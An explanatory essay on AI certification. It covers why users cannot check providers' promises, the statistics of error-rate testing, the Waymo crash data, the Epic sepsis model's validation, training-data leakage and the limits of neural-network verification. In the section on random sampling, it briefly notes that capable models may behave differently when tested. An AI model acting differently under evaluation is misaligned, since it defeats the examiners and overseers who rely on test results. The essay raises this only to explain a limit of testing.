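# Verifying claims about AI applications: why users cannot easily do it and what expert certification can add

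## The argument for certifying AI and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence (AI) certification, an independent organisation examines an AI application, or the company behind it, and confirms in writing that it meets stated requirements. Certification is much older than AI. Independent bodies also certify electrical appliances for fire safety and factories for their quality management. In 2019, a German research team put the argument for extending the practice to AI into two sentences.

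Cremers, Englander and colleagues wrote in *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that AI applications often use very large amounts of data and highly complex models, so users can hardly check in practice "whether the assured features are being fulfilled". They added that certification based on "professional and neutral checks" can create trust and acceptance among companies, users and society. The team included computer scientists from the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS), philosophers from the University of Bonn and lawyers from the University of Cologne, with sponsorship from the state of North Rhine-Westphalia.

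The German original by Cremers and colleagues, *Vertrauenswürdiger Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, is a little more precise. Its term for "assured features" is *zugesicherte Eigenschaften*, qualities that somebody has promised, and the checks have to be *sachkundig*, which means expert and not just professional. An assured property is therefore a quality that the provider (the company that builds or sells the application) promises. A user is any person or company that relies on the application without having built it.

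The two sentences contain four claims:

1. Users cannot check for themselves whether an application has its assured properties.
2. Experts can.
3. A certificate gives an accurate account of what the experts found.
4. Companies and the public respond to the certificate by trusting the application more.

Any of these could be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

The least controversial part of the argument is that users cannot easily check claims about AI applications. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, likewise argued that people outside an AI company are often ill-equipped to judge whether its conduct matches its stated principles. But some of the reasons users cannot check are also reasons to doubt that experts can. Cremers and colleagues describe many models as black boxes and write that classic software tests fail on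 them. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the assessment catalogue that grew out of the project, concede that even experts often find it hard to understand how the models work.

When a model is too complex for users to understand, examiners face the same obstacle, so their advantage has to come from something other than better insight into the model. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) notes that users typically lack both the data and the expertise to understand AI systems. Examiners can supply both, which is a plausible source of their advantage. For example, a test laboratory can run a diagnostic app on ten thousand photographs with known diagnoses, which a patient cannot do.

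Even a competent examination can end in a misleading certificate. Cihon and colleagues use the term "decoupling" for cases where an application passes without meeting the criteria or fails despite meeting them. They also describe a less obvious failure, in which the certifier enforces the criteria properly but the criteria do not produce the result their designers wanted. For instance, a certifier could keep requiring a particular training dataset long after better ones have appeared.

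The claim about trust concerns people's behaviour, and the white paper contains no data on it. A system is trustworthy if it deserves reliance and trusted if people are willing to rely on it, and it can be either without being the other. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) restates the case for certification and cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of the American public, and 55% of the AI experts questioned, doubted that companies would handle AI responsibly. The survey is good evidence that trust is lacking, but it doesn't show whether certificates would increase it.

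Building the expert examination also took longer than the team had hoped. Fraunhofer IAIS's press release, *Building trust in artificial intelligence*, announced a first inspection catalogue for the beginning of 2020, with certification to follow. The catalogue appeared in German in July 2021. A follow-up project started in March 2021, and the partners have extended it to December 2026, according to *Certified AI*, a page by the German standards institute DIN.

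### What providers promise, and to whom

Most of the promises at issue concern safety, reliability or compliance with the law. For example, the provider of a phone app that checks photos of moles might promise safety, meaning that the app will send people to a doctor when in doubt and will not wrongly reassure them. A provider selling a car factory a camera system that inspects doors for dents might promise reliability, such as missing no more than one dented door in a thousand. A provider selling a bank software that scores loan applicants might promise that it complies with equal-treatment law.

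The claim that users cannot check an AI application is nearly true of the patient but somewhat exaggerated for the factory. The factory sees thousands of doors a week and can have a worker re-inspect some of them by hand, so it can roughly estimate the error rate itself. The patient sees one case and may not learn for years whether the answer was right. The bank falls in between, because it has plenty of cases but must decide what equal treatment means before it can count anything. Cremers and colleagues distinguish group fairness, where results such as the rate of correct predictions must be comparable across groups, from individual fairness, where like individuals must receive like treatment. An application can satisfy one and fail the other.

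Brundage and colleagues use the term "verifiable claims" only for falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can support or undermine, and they accept that not all important claims qualify. For example, the claim that a system misses at most one dented door in a thousand is verifiable, but the claim that it was "built responsibly" is too vague to check until someone specifies what that requires.

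### Learned and programmed systems

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. A bank's old lending program might contain a line that refuses any loan whose instalments exceed forty per cent of the applicant's income. An auditor can find that line, compare it with the law and work out how it will affect every future applicant.

A learned system has no such line. Its developers choose a general form of model, often a neural network, which consists of many simple, connected calculations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. In the standard procedure, as Poretschkin and colleagues describe it, the weights usually start at random values. The developers feed in examples with known answers, for instance past loans with a note of whether the borrower repaid. A formula called the loss function measures how far the model's answers are from the known ones, and the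 training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. In symbols, the program searches for weights *w* that make the sum of *L*(*f*(*x*, *w*), *y*) over all the examples small, where *x* is a loan application, *y* is what became of the loan, *f*(*x*, *w*) is the model's prediction and *L* is the loss. The developers then measure the model's performance on test data that they did not use in training.

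Training produces a list of millions, sometimes billions, of numbers. These numbers encode the bank's lending policy, but nobody wrote that policy down, and it may not be the one anyone had in mind. Cremers and colleagues mention an image-recognition system that identified horses by a watermark on the photographs rather than by the animal's shape. No programmer had written a rule about watermarks, so reading the code would not have revealed one.

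Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty*, a project on measuring the uncertainty of AI systems, starts from the premise that nobody can guarantee individual results from systems that learn from data. A provider can therefore usually promise only an error rate under stated conditions, if the promise is to be honest. Checking that promise means testing the system on many cases and counting the errors.

The contrast has exceptions. Some learned models are fairly easy to read. Poretschkin and colleagues note that decision trees, which sort cases through a series of branching questions, may meet transparency requirements better than neural networks. Many applications also combine a learned model with rules that people wrote.

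### The parts of an AI application

The model is only one part of what the user buys. In the mole app, ordinary software first crops the photograph and rejects blurred ones. The model then estimates the chance of cancer, say 4%, and other software compares that estimate with a threshold and displays advice. Poretschkin and colleagues call the model, together with the calculations that prepare its input and process its output, the "AI component". They call the software and equipment around it the "embedding", which can also detect failures of the AI component and intervene.

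So the provider can make the app safer or more dangerous without changing the model. If the provider lowers the threshold from 5% to 2%, the app sends more people to the doctor, including our patient with the 4% estimate. An app that combines a mediocre model with cautious software may be safer than one that gives an excellent model's output directly to the user.

The user never sees the training data that determined the model's weights. If few of the photographs show people with dark skin, the app may well perform worse for them, and nothing on the screen will reveal it. The provider may not know much about the data either. In *KI-Zertifizierung und Absicherung im Kontext des EU AI Act*, a later Fraunhofer white paper, Kutz, Göbels and colleagues point to general-purpose models that serve as the basis for many specific applications. When a company builds on another firm's model, the data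 used to train that model also affect the company's application.

Before an AI application can be examined, someone has to define what belongs to it. In Poretschkin and colleagues' example of pedestrian detection in a self-driving car, the AI application includes the software that checks the detector's output for consistency but not the software that plans the route. A certificate for the detector would therefore not cover the route planner or the car as a whole.

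### Who assesses, and what a certificate confirms

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a set of definitions by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether something meets stated requirements, and the definitions depend on who carries it out.

In a self-assessment, or first-party assessment, the provider examines its own application. A customer assessment, or second-party assessment, is done by someone with a user's interest in the result, such as a bank that tests scoring software before signing the contract. ISO/IEC also include consumer organisations and regulators who act to protect consumers in this category. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the result. An assessment by an outside consultant is still a self-assessment if the provider hires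 the consultant and controls the work.

Self-assessment is cheap, and nobody has better access to the system than its maker. But the maker has a conflict of interest, which led Cihon and colleagues to rate provider-issued certificates as highly feasible but low in accuracy. Companies can also end internal scrutiny without outsiders noticing much. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recall that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division. Customers have better incentives, and a large bank might manage an assessment, but most users, such as patients, lack the necessary data and skill. That leaves assessment by a third party, which Kim (2026) also chose in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* in order to prevent conflicts of interest. However, *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists the CertifAIEd programme of the engineers'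 association IEEE as one of the few third-party schemes that assess AI systems against ethical criteria such as fairness.

Certification, in the strict sense, is a written confirmation by an independent third party that stated requirements are met. A statement issued by the provider itself is properly called a declaration. Papers on AI often call this "self-certification" instead, as in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which recommends the Fraunhofer catalogue for that purpose, so a buyer who sees the word "certified" needs to find out who did the certifying. ISO/IEC also caution that a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

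Accreditation is one level above certification. An accreditation body confirms that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent, but does not examine the AI application itself. The 2019 plan called for accredited examiners so that users who cannot judge an application would not have to judge its examiner as well. The standards organisations play no part in this. According to ISO's *conformity assessment* page, ISO leaves certification to outside bodies, even though many certificates refer to its standards.

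A third party can carry out a product assessment, which examines a particular application and its behaviour, or a process assessment, which examines how an organisation develops and runs its AI. The best-known standard for process assessment is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that it is not a technical specification for individual AI systems. The maker of the mole app could hold a genuine certificate under this standard, and the patient would still not know how often the app misses a melanoma.

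Papakonstantinou and colleagues make this objection strongly, using the comparison of a car. Buyers want to know how it performs on the road, not only that the factory followed good practice. But process assessment can reveal things that no test of the finished product will show. Cihon and colleagues give the example of how thoroughly the provider tested a system before release, which outsiders cannot learn without inside information. Kim found that few of the existing resources for evaluating AI cover both the process and its outcomes. The Fraunhofer catalogue is mainly a guide to product assessment, but Poretschkin and colleagues added requirements for the organisation because an AI application can change after the assessment.

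## How much testing it takes to check a claim

The number of cases needed to check a claimed error rate depends mainly on how low that rate is. In medicine and traffic, where a claim is of little use unless the promised rate is very low, the number soon exceeds what an ordinary user can collect.

### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose the mole app's provider promises that at most one answer in 10,000 will be harmful, meaning that it tells a person with melanoma not to worry. An examiner runs the app on *n* randomly chosen cases and finds no harmful answers. Whether this result supports the promise depends on *n*.

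Let *p* be the highest error rate the promise allows. If the cases are independent of one another, a system with that error rate gets a single case right with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The examiner wants a test that such a system would rarely survive, and by convention "rarely" means 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

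*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. For an error rate of one in 10,000, the full formula gives 29,956 cases and the shortcut gives 30,000.

The resulting "95% confidence" means that if the promise were false, the system would get through the test without an error at most one time in twenty. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the promise is true.

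Now suppose a medical practice tries the app on 200 patients before relying on it. If the true error rate is ten times worse than promised, one in 1,000, the practice still has an 82% chance of seeing no harmful error at all (0.999 to the power of 200). If the promise is true, the chance is 98%. A clean trial of 200 therefore tells the practice almost nothing about which of the two apps it has bought. For less demanding promises, 200 cases are worth much more:

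| Promised error rate | Error-free cases needed | Chance that 200 cases show no error if the true rate is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 13% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 98% |

Users can check an application's promises about common errors, but not its promises about rare ones. Examiners with modest budgets cannot check promises about rare errors either. A laboratory that runs the app on ten thousand photographs without a harmful error has shown, at 95% confidence, only that the rate of harmful errors is below about one in 3,300.

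The test also fails many apps that meet their claim. An app with half the promised error rate would still make at least one error in 30,000 cases 78% of the time. The examiner can allow for an error or two, but then needs more cases to reach the same confidence, about 47,000 if one error is acceptable and 63,000 if two are. The 5% chance that an app just at the limit passes applies to a single attempt. If a provider can submit twenty such versions, the chance that at least one passes without an error is 64%, so a certifier that allows unlimited retakes is not testing at 95% confidence.

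The amount of testing also depends on which cases the error rate covers. The camera system in the car factory was supposed to miss no more than one *dented* door in a thousand. Checking that takes about 3,000 dented doors, and if one door in a hundred has a dent, the factory must inspect about 300,000 doors by hand to find them. At thousands of doors a week, that could take a year or more. Even a user with plenty of cases therefore needs a long time to confirm that a system is good, though it can spot a bad one quickly.

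An average rate can also hide harm concentrated in a small group. Suppose 1% of the mole app's users belong to a group whose skin the training photographs hardly covered. The app could give harmful answers to one in a hundred of them and to nobody else, and still meet its promised overall rate of one in 10,000. A random test of 30,000 cases would include only about 300 people from the group, and even if none of them received a harmful answer, that would only support a claim that the group's rate is no higher than one in a hundred. To confirm the promised rate for the group, the examiner needs 30,000 of its members, which means three million cases if the sampling is purely random. Seeking out members of the group requires far fewer cases, but the examiner has to know in advance which group to look for.

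### What the mileage of self-driving cars shows

In the best-known application of this arithmetic, Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as a case, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

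That was their most optimistic figure, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take a fleet 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would also need other methods, such as simulation. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

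*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an engineer's 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, objects that the calculation starts from complete ignorance. It argues that nobody builds a car without precautions that give some confidence beforehand, so the useful question is how much confidence the driving adds. The objection is sound, and counting earlier evidence can greatly reduce the number of test cases needed. Suppose earlier evidence about the mole app has left only two possibilities, the promised rate or one ten times worse, and favours the first by nine to one. Then 3,000 clean cases, a tenth of the full number, raise the probability of the promised rate from 90% to over 99%. If the earlier evidence leaves the odds even, the same cases raise it to only 94%. The amount of testing needed therefore depends on earlier evidence, which usually comes from the provider, and the post concedes that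 strong claims remain hard to prove.

Since then, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has driven a good part of the distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over those miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, and in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure means about 3 such crashes instead of the 58 expected from the benchmark, a gap too wide to be plausibly explained by chance.

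The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar result with its own method. It took the crash reports that operators had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. The result varied between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

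Kalra and Paddock were too pessimistic about injuries, partly because they assumed a fleet of 100 cars and a modest improvement over human drivers. Waymo (2026) put the company's total at more than 220 million miles at the end of March, and it added roughly 50 million more by the end of June. Their point about deaths still stands. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles of their most optimistic case, but it does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. As indirect evidence, it cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but their reliability depends on how accurate the simulator is.

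This record is a limited model for certification for two reasons. First, a certificate is supposed to come before release, but most of the miles came after it, from carrying paying passengers on public roads. Second, outsiders could calculate a crash rate only because Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily. Operators must report crashes but not miles, and IIHS could not calculate rates for the other companies.

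Waymo's comparison also covers only surface streets, because the company has too few freeway miles to analyse. On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101 six days earlier, and that another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. An earlier restriction in May had led to corrective measures, but the department still found "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (quoted in Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

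None of this contradicts the crash statistics. The incidents at the construction site caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of crashes would have missed them even if it had included freeways. The test was very large, but it measured crashes on city streets, and the regulator was asking about construction zones on freeways.

### Which cases count

The formula for *n* assumes that the test cases are drawn at random from the cases the system will meet in use. If they are not, a larger sample does not help. Testing the mole app on thirty thousand sharp, well-lit photographs from dermatology clinics reveals little about how it will perform on pictures people take of their own backs in the bathroom. This difference between the test cases and the cases in use is called distribution shift.

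*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023) sets out what a test needs in order to avoid this. Nessler and Hochreiter are machine-learning researchers, and Doms works for TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company. Their proposal has three elements, which TÜV Austria has since built into its audit catalog.

The first is a precise definition of the application domain. No formula can describe every photograph that users might take of a mole, so Nessler and colleagues ask for a description of how one could gather a random case. For a medical application, it would specify details such as the camera resolution or X-ray machine model, how patients are to position themselves, and which ethnic groups the application serves. The description must be clear enough for people who know the field but did not build the system to agree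 on what belongs in the sample. "Photographs taken by adults in Austria, indoors, with a phone from the attached list" comes much closer to meeting that standard than "photographs of moles", which would fail it. A buyer in another country could also see from the longer description that the result may not apply there.

The next step is to set minimum performance requirements, which have to follow from a risk analysis. In conventional engineering, the risk analysis often uses a known likelihood that a component will fail. For learned systems, Nessler and colleagues want to reverse the order, so that the analysis determines how likely a harmful error is allowed to be and the test then checks whether the model meets that target. Without a target, the examiner can measure an error rate but has no basis for passing or failing the model.

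The third element is a test on independent random samples from the defined domain. The developers must have no information about these samples, either from the training data or from what the engineers know when they design the model. The authors therefore insist on drawing the samples after training has finished, and they reject fixed test sets for certification. Researchers compare methods on fixed sets, known as benchmarks, which works tolerably well as long as little depends on the result. But when a certificate depends on the result, nobody can rule out that some of the test has ended up in the training.

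A strict test of the mole app would need tens of thousands of new photographs, each with a reliable diagnosis, and the next applicant would need another set. Nessler and colleagues accept that this effort is unavoidable for many applications. They allow some shortcuts if the examiner can justify them mathematically for the application in question. For example, the examiner might use artificial cases for part of the test, or sample more heavily where errors are most dangerous and correct for it afterwards. TÜV Austria has a commercial interest in concluding that AI systems need extensive outside testing, but the statistics are textbook material and the problems do occur in practice. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) lists leaked test data and inadequate definitions of the domain among the common pitfalls that TÜV Austria's auditors encountered.

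Random sampling measures how well a system performs in ordinary use, not how well it performs when someone is trying to make it fail. Its results are also reliable only if the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, which is not a safe assumption for the most capable models.

### What the training data hides

When the training data is very large, it is hard to establish that the test cases are independent of it. An examiner can compare the test cases one by one with a few thousand photographs that a developer collected from two hospitals. But if the developer copied billions of images or pages from the internet, any test case that was ever online may be among them, perhaps cropped or translated, and the model may have learned the answer.

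Test cases that leaked into the training data make a system look better than it is. Suppose a model gets 10% of new cases wrong, but 30% of the test cases were in its training data and it answers all of those correctly. The measured error rate will be 7%. In a test for rare errors, leaked cases provide no evidence about how often the system fails on new ones. Suppose a system makes no errors on 30,000 photographs, but half of them had leaked. The examiner, who cannot detect the leak from the result, has effectively tested only 15,000 and can support an error rate of one in 5,000, rather than the one in 10,000 on the certificate.

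Even developers may not know what their data contains. In 2022, the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion links to captioned images that it had gathered automatically from the web. Developers used it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit that identified more than 3,000 suspected entries of child sexual abuse material in the collection, in part by comparing its images with digital fingerprints of known material. Outside organisations confirmed many of these entries. LAION took the collection offline.

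Thiel could do this audit because LAION-5B was public. Someone who buys an application trained on an undisclosed collection cannot do the same, and an examiner can do so only with the provider's cooperation. The audit also required specialised tools, because three thousand entries in five billion is fewer than one in a million, and a person looking through the images would be unlikely to find one.

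Testing the finished system seems enough to check a promise about error rates, as long as the test cases are new, but no number of test cases can confirm a promise that the provider obtained its training data lawfully. Nessler and colleagues lean toward the view that training data hardly matters if the finished system passes a proper test. They consider it perfectly legitimate for developers to select training cases by hand if that improves the result, and they call it a fallacy to think that "representative" training data guarantees a fair model.

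### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have thousands of cases, and their staff can judge the outcomes. Even so, hundreds of American hospitals introduced a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the system turned out to be much less accurate than its provider had reported.

The provider was Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software. Its sepsis model calculated a risk score for each patient from their record. Epic had reported that the model's "area under the curve" was 0.76 to 0.83. This figure is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would achieve 0.5, and a perfect model would achieve 1.

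Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported that the records covered 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and that sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The model's area under the curve was 0.63. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, according to Jercich's summary of the results in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

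Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Both sides could therefore have calculated correctly. A hospital would naturally have assumed that Epic's figure counted patients who had sepsis, but it was based on codes that staff enter for billing.

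A second weakness closely resembles leakage. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by detecting that suspicion. Such a prediction may be accurate, but it comes too late to be of much use.

Results also differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside evaluations of the first version produced values from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on a favourable evaluation from elsewhere could easily have been misled.

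Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that this version is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Epic reported values of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) then tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, using the scores it produced in live operation, and found values of 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. The new version performed better than the old one at every site, and Epic's figures had, if anything, understated its performance.

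A ward needs to know much more than these figures show. When the researchers set the alarm threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. That threshold ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so copying another hospital's threshold could produce far too many alarms or far too few. The results also depended on how the researchers counted. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the model scored 0.90 when they assessed it once per patient encounter, but 0.76 when they assessed each of the scores it issues every 15 minutes for the rest of the stay.

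Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that period. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. This is a defensible definition of the domain, but a hospital that sees only "0.82" would not know that the figure leaves out almost a third of the patients with sepsis at the Michigan site.

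Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally before relying on it, and note that health systems commonly introduce such tools without this check. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

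## Why inspecting the model does not settle the matter

An examiner with only the finished system can run cases through it and count the errors, while one who also has the model can look inside. Winter, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz, object to calling such models black boxes. They prefer "glass boxes" because anyone who has the model can reproduce every numerical operation in it. But they concede that the operations interact in too many ways for a person to understand the decision process as a whole.

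A proof doesn't require that kind of understanding. A neural network is a long formula, and mathematicians can prove that a formula never exceeds some value without understanding what it does. If an examiner could prove that the mole app never wrongly reassures a patient, nobody would have to collect 30,000 new photographs.

### Proving a property of a small network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in some region. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual definition: for a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *S* of unacceptable outputs, the verifier must show that *f*(*x*) lies outside *S* for every *x* in *X*. The great advantage over testing is that *X* can be infinite.

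Suppose the mole app estimates a 4% chance of cancer for a patient's photograph and recommends a doctor whenever the estimate is 2% or more. The provider promises that the recommendation for this photograph does not depend on its brightness. Let *x* be the change in brightness, from −1 for the darkest version to 1 for the brightest. A real image model has thousands of inputs, but a toy version can make do with one input and two neurons:

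*a* = max(0, *x*)

*b* = max(0, −*x*)

estimate = 4 − 1.5*a* − 1.2*b*

The function max(0, *z*), known as ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. It is one of the most common components of neural networks. Here *a* responds to brighter versions of the picture and *b* to darker ones.

The examiner could try a thousand brightness values and still leave the values in between unchecked. A proof can start with rough bounds. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so the estimate cannot fall below 4 − 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.3. That is less than 2, so the rough bounds do not prove the promise. They are too loose because they allow the picture to be brighter and darker at the same time.

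Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter lower bound. If *x* is zero or more, *b* is 0 and the estimate is 4 − 1.5*x*, which is at least 2.5. If *x* is negative, *a* is 0 and the estimate is 4 + 1.2*x*, which is at least 2.8. Both are above 2, so the promise holds for every brightness in the range.

If the formula contained 2.5*a* instead of 1.5*a*, the proof would fail at *x* = 1, where the estimate is 1.5%. A verifier would report *x* = 1 as a counterexample, which anyone could confirm by running the model once.

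### Why larger networks are hard to verify

Each ReLU neuron is either on (it passes its number along) or off (it outputs zero). Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on, the rest is a routine calculation. But *n* neurons have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Good verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations by calculating bounds for a whole region and splitting it into cases only where the bounds are too loose to decide the question. However, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed violation is quick to check, but finding one, or ruling one out, is in the worst case as hard as solving the hardest logic puzzles whose solutions are quick to check. No known method is fast for all such puzzles, and most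 computer scientists believe none exists.

Verifying a network can be hard because the network can contain a logic puzzle. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of test problems built to do this. Each puzzle asks for true or false values for up to 100 variables that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "A or B or not C". The network has one input per variable, and its main output reaches 1 only if the inputs solve the puzzle. A second output excludes values between true and false. Proving that the main output never reaches 1 is then the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every puzzle of this kind.

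This result applies to the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. Four of the tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of the puzzle networks. An examiner therefore cannot know in advance whether verification will be quick or impractically slow.

Katz and colleagues tried their method on networks for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the flight situation and five outputs corresponding to turning instructions. One property they checked was that the system must not report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking a single property originally took from seconds to days, and some calculations never finished.

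The tools have improved considerably since then. In the 2026 competition, three of them answered all 186 questions about the same networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, which would matter just as much to an examiner.

### What current verifiers can handle

The competition's main track contained 3,373 problems. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A selection of its results shows what kinds of properties these were:

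| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Correct instruction over ranges of flight data | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions over the whole range of states | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for everything in a region around known sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
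| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The property being proved matters at least as much as the model's size, which the last row suggests is no longer an obstacle. Each of the 18 proofs concerns one photograph and slight changes to its pixels. In the object-recognition problems, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. Such a proof, called a robustness proof, shows that the label stays the same, but not that it is right. If the mole app mistakes a melanoma for a harmless spot, a verifier may be able to prove that it will make the same mistake for every slight change in brightness.

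Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that specialists trained this way to sort small photographs into ten classes. For very slight pixel changes, the best network classified 84% of the pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness to those changes for 66%. For changes four times as large, the figures were about 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of the same pictures correctly. A provider who offered provable robustness at these accuracy levels would be selling a less accurate product, and a patient might reasonably prefer the more accurate one.

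Verifiers are programs and can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The runner-up, which its developers produced in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, had none. In a set of 200 problems on vision transformers, a type of image network, one tool reported proofs for all 200 and the next best for 123. The first tool may be better, but the people who proposed the set had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues warn that such a set may fail to expose false proofs.

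An examiner can check a counterexample by running the model, but usually has to trust the tool when it reports a proof. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to output their proofs in full so that separate software can check them. Many methods are also based on exact arithmetic, while real computers round numbers, so the verdict in cases very close to the limit can depend on how a particular machine rounds.

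### Properties that nobody can write down

Even a perfect verifier would need a precise statement of what to prove. The aircraft networks have five inputs with a physical meaning, such as a distance or a speed, so an engineer can define "straight ahead and approaching" as a range of numbers. The equivalent for the mole app would be "every photograph of a melanoma", and nobody can define that set in pixels, because such a definition would itself be a perfect melanoma detector.

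Researchers can partly get around this by attaching a second network that generates pictures from a few meaningful numbers, such as the distance to the car in front, and verifying the two networks together. One set of competition problems asked whether the combined network's distance estimate stays close to the distance used to generate the picture, and the best tools settled 20 of the 21 cases. But these proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce, and finding out whether those resemble what a real camera sees still requires testing.

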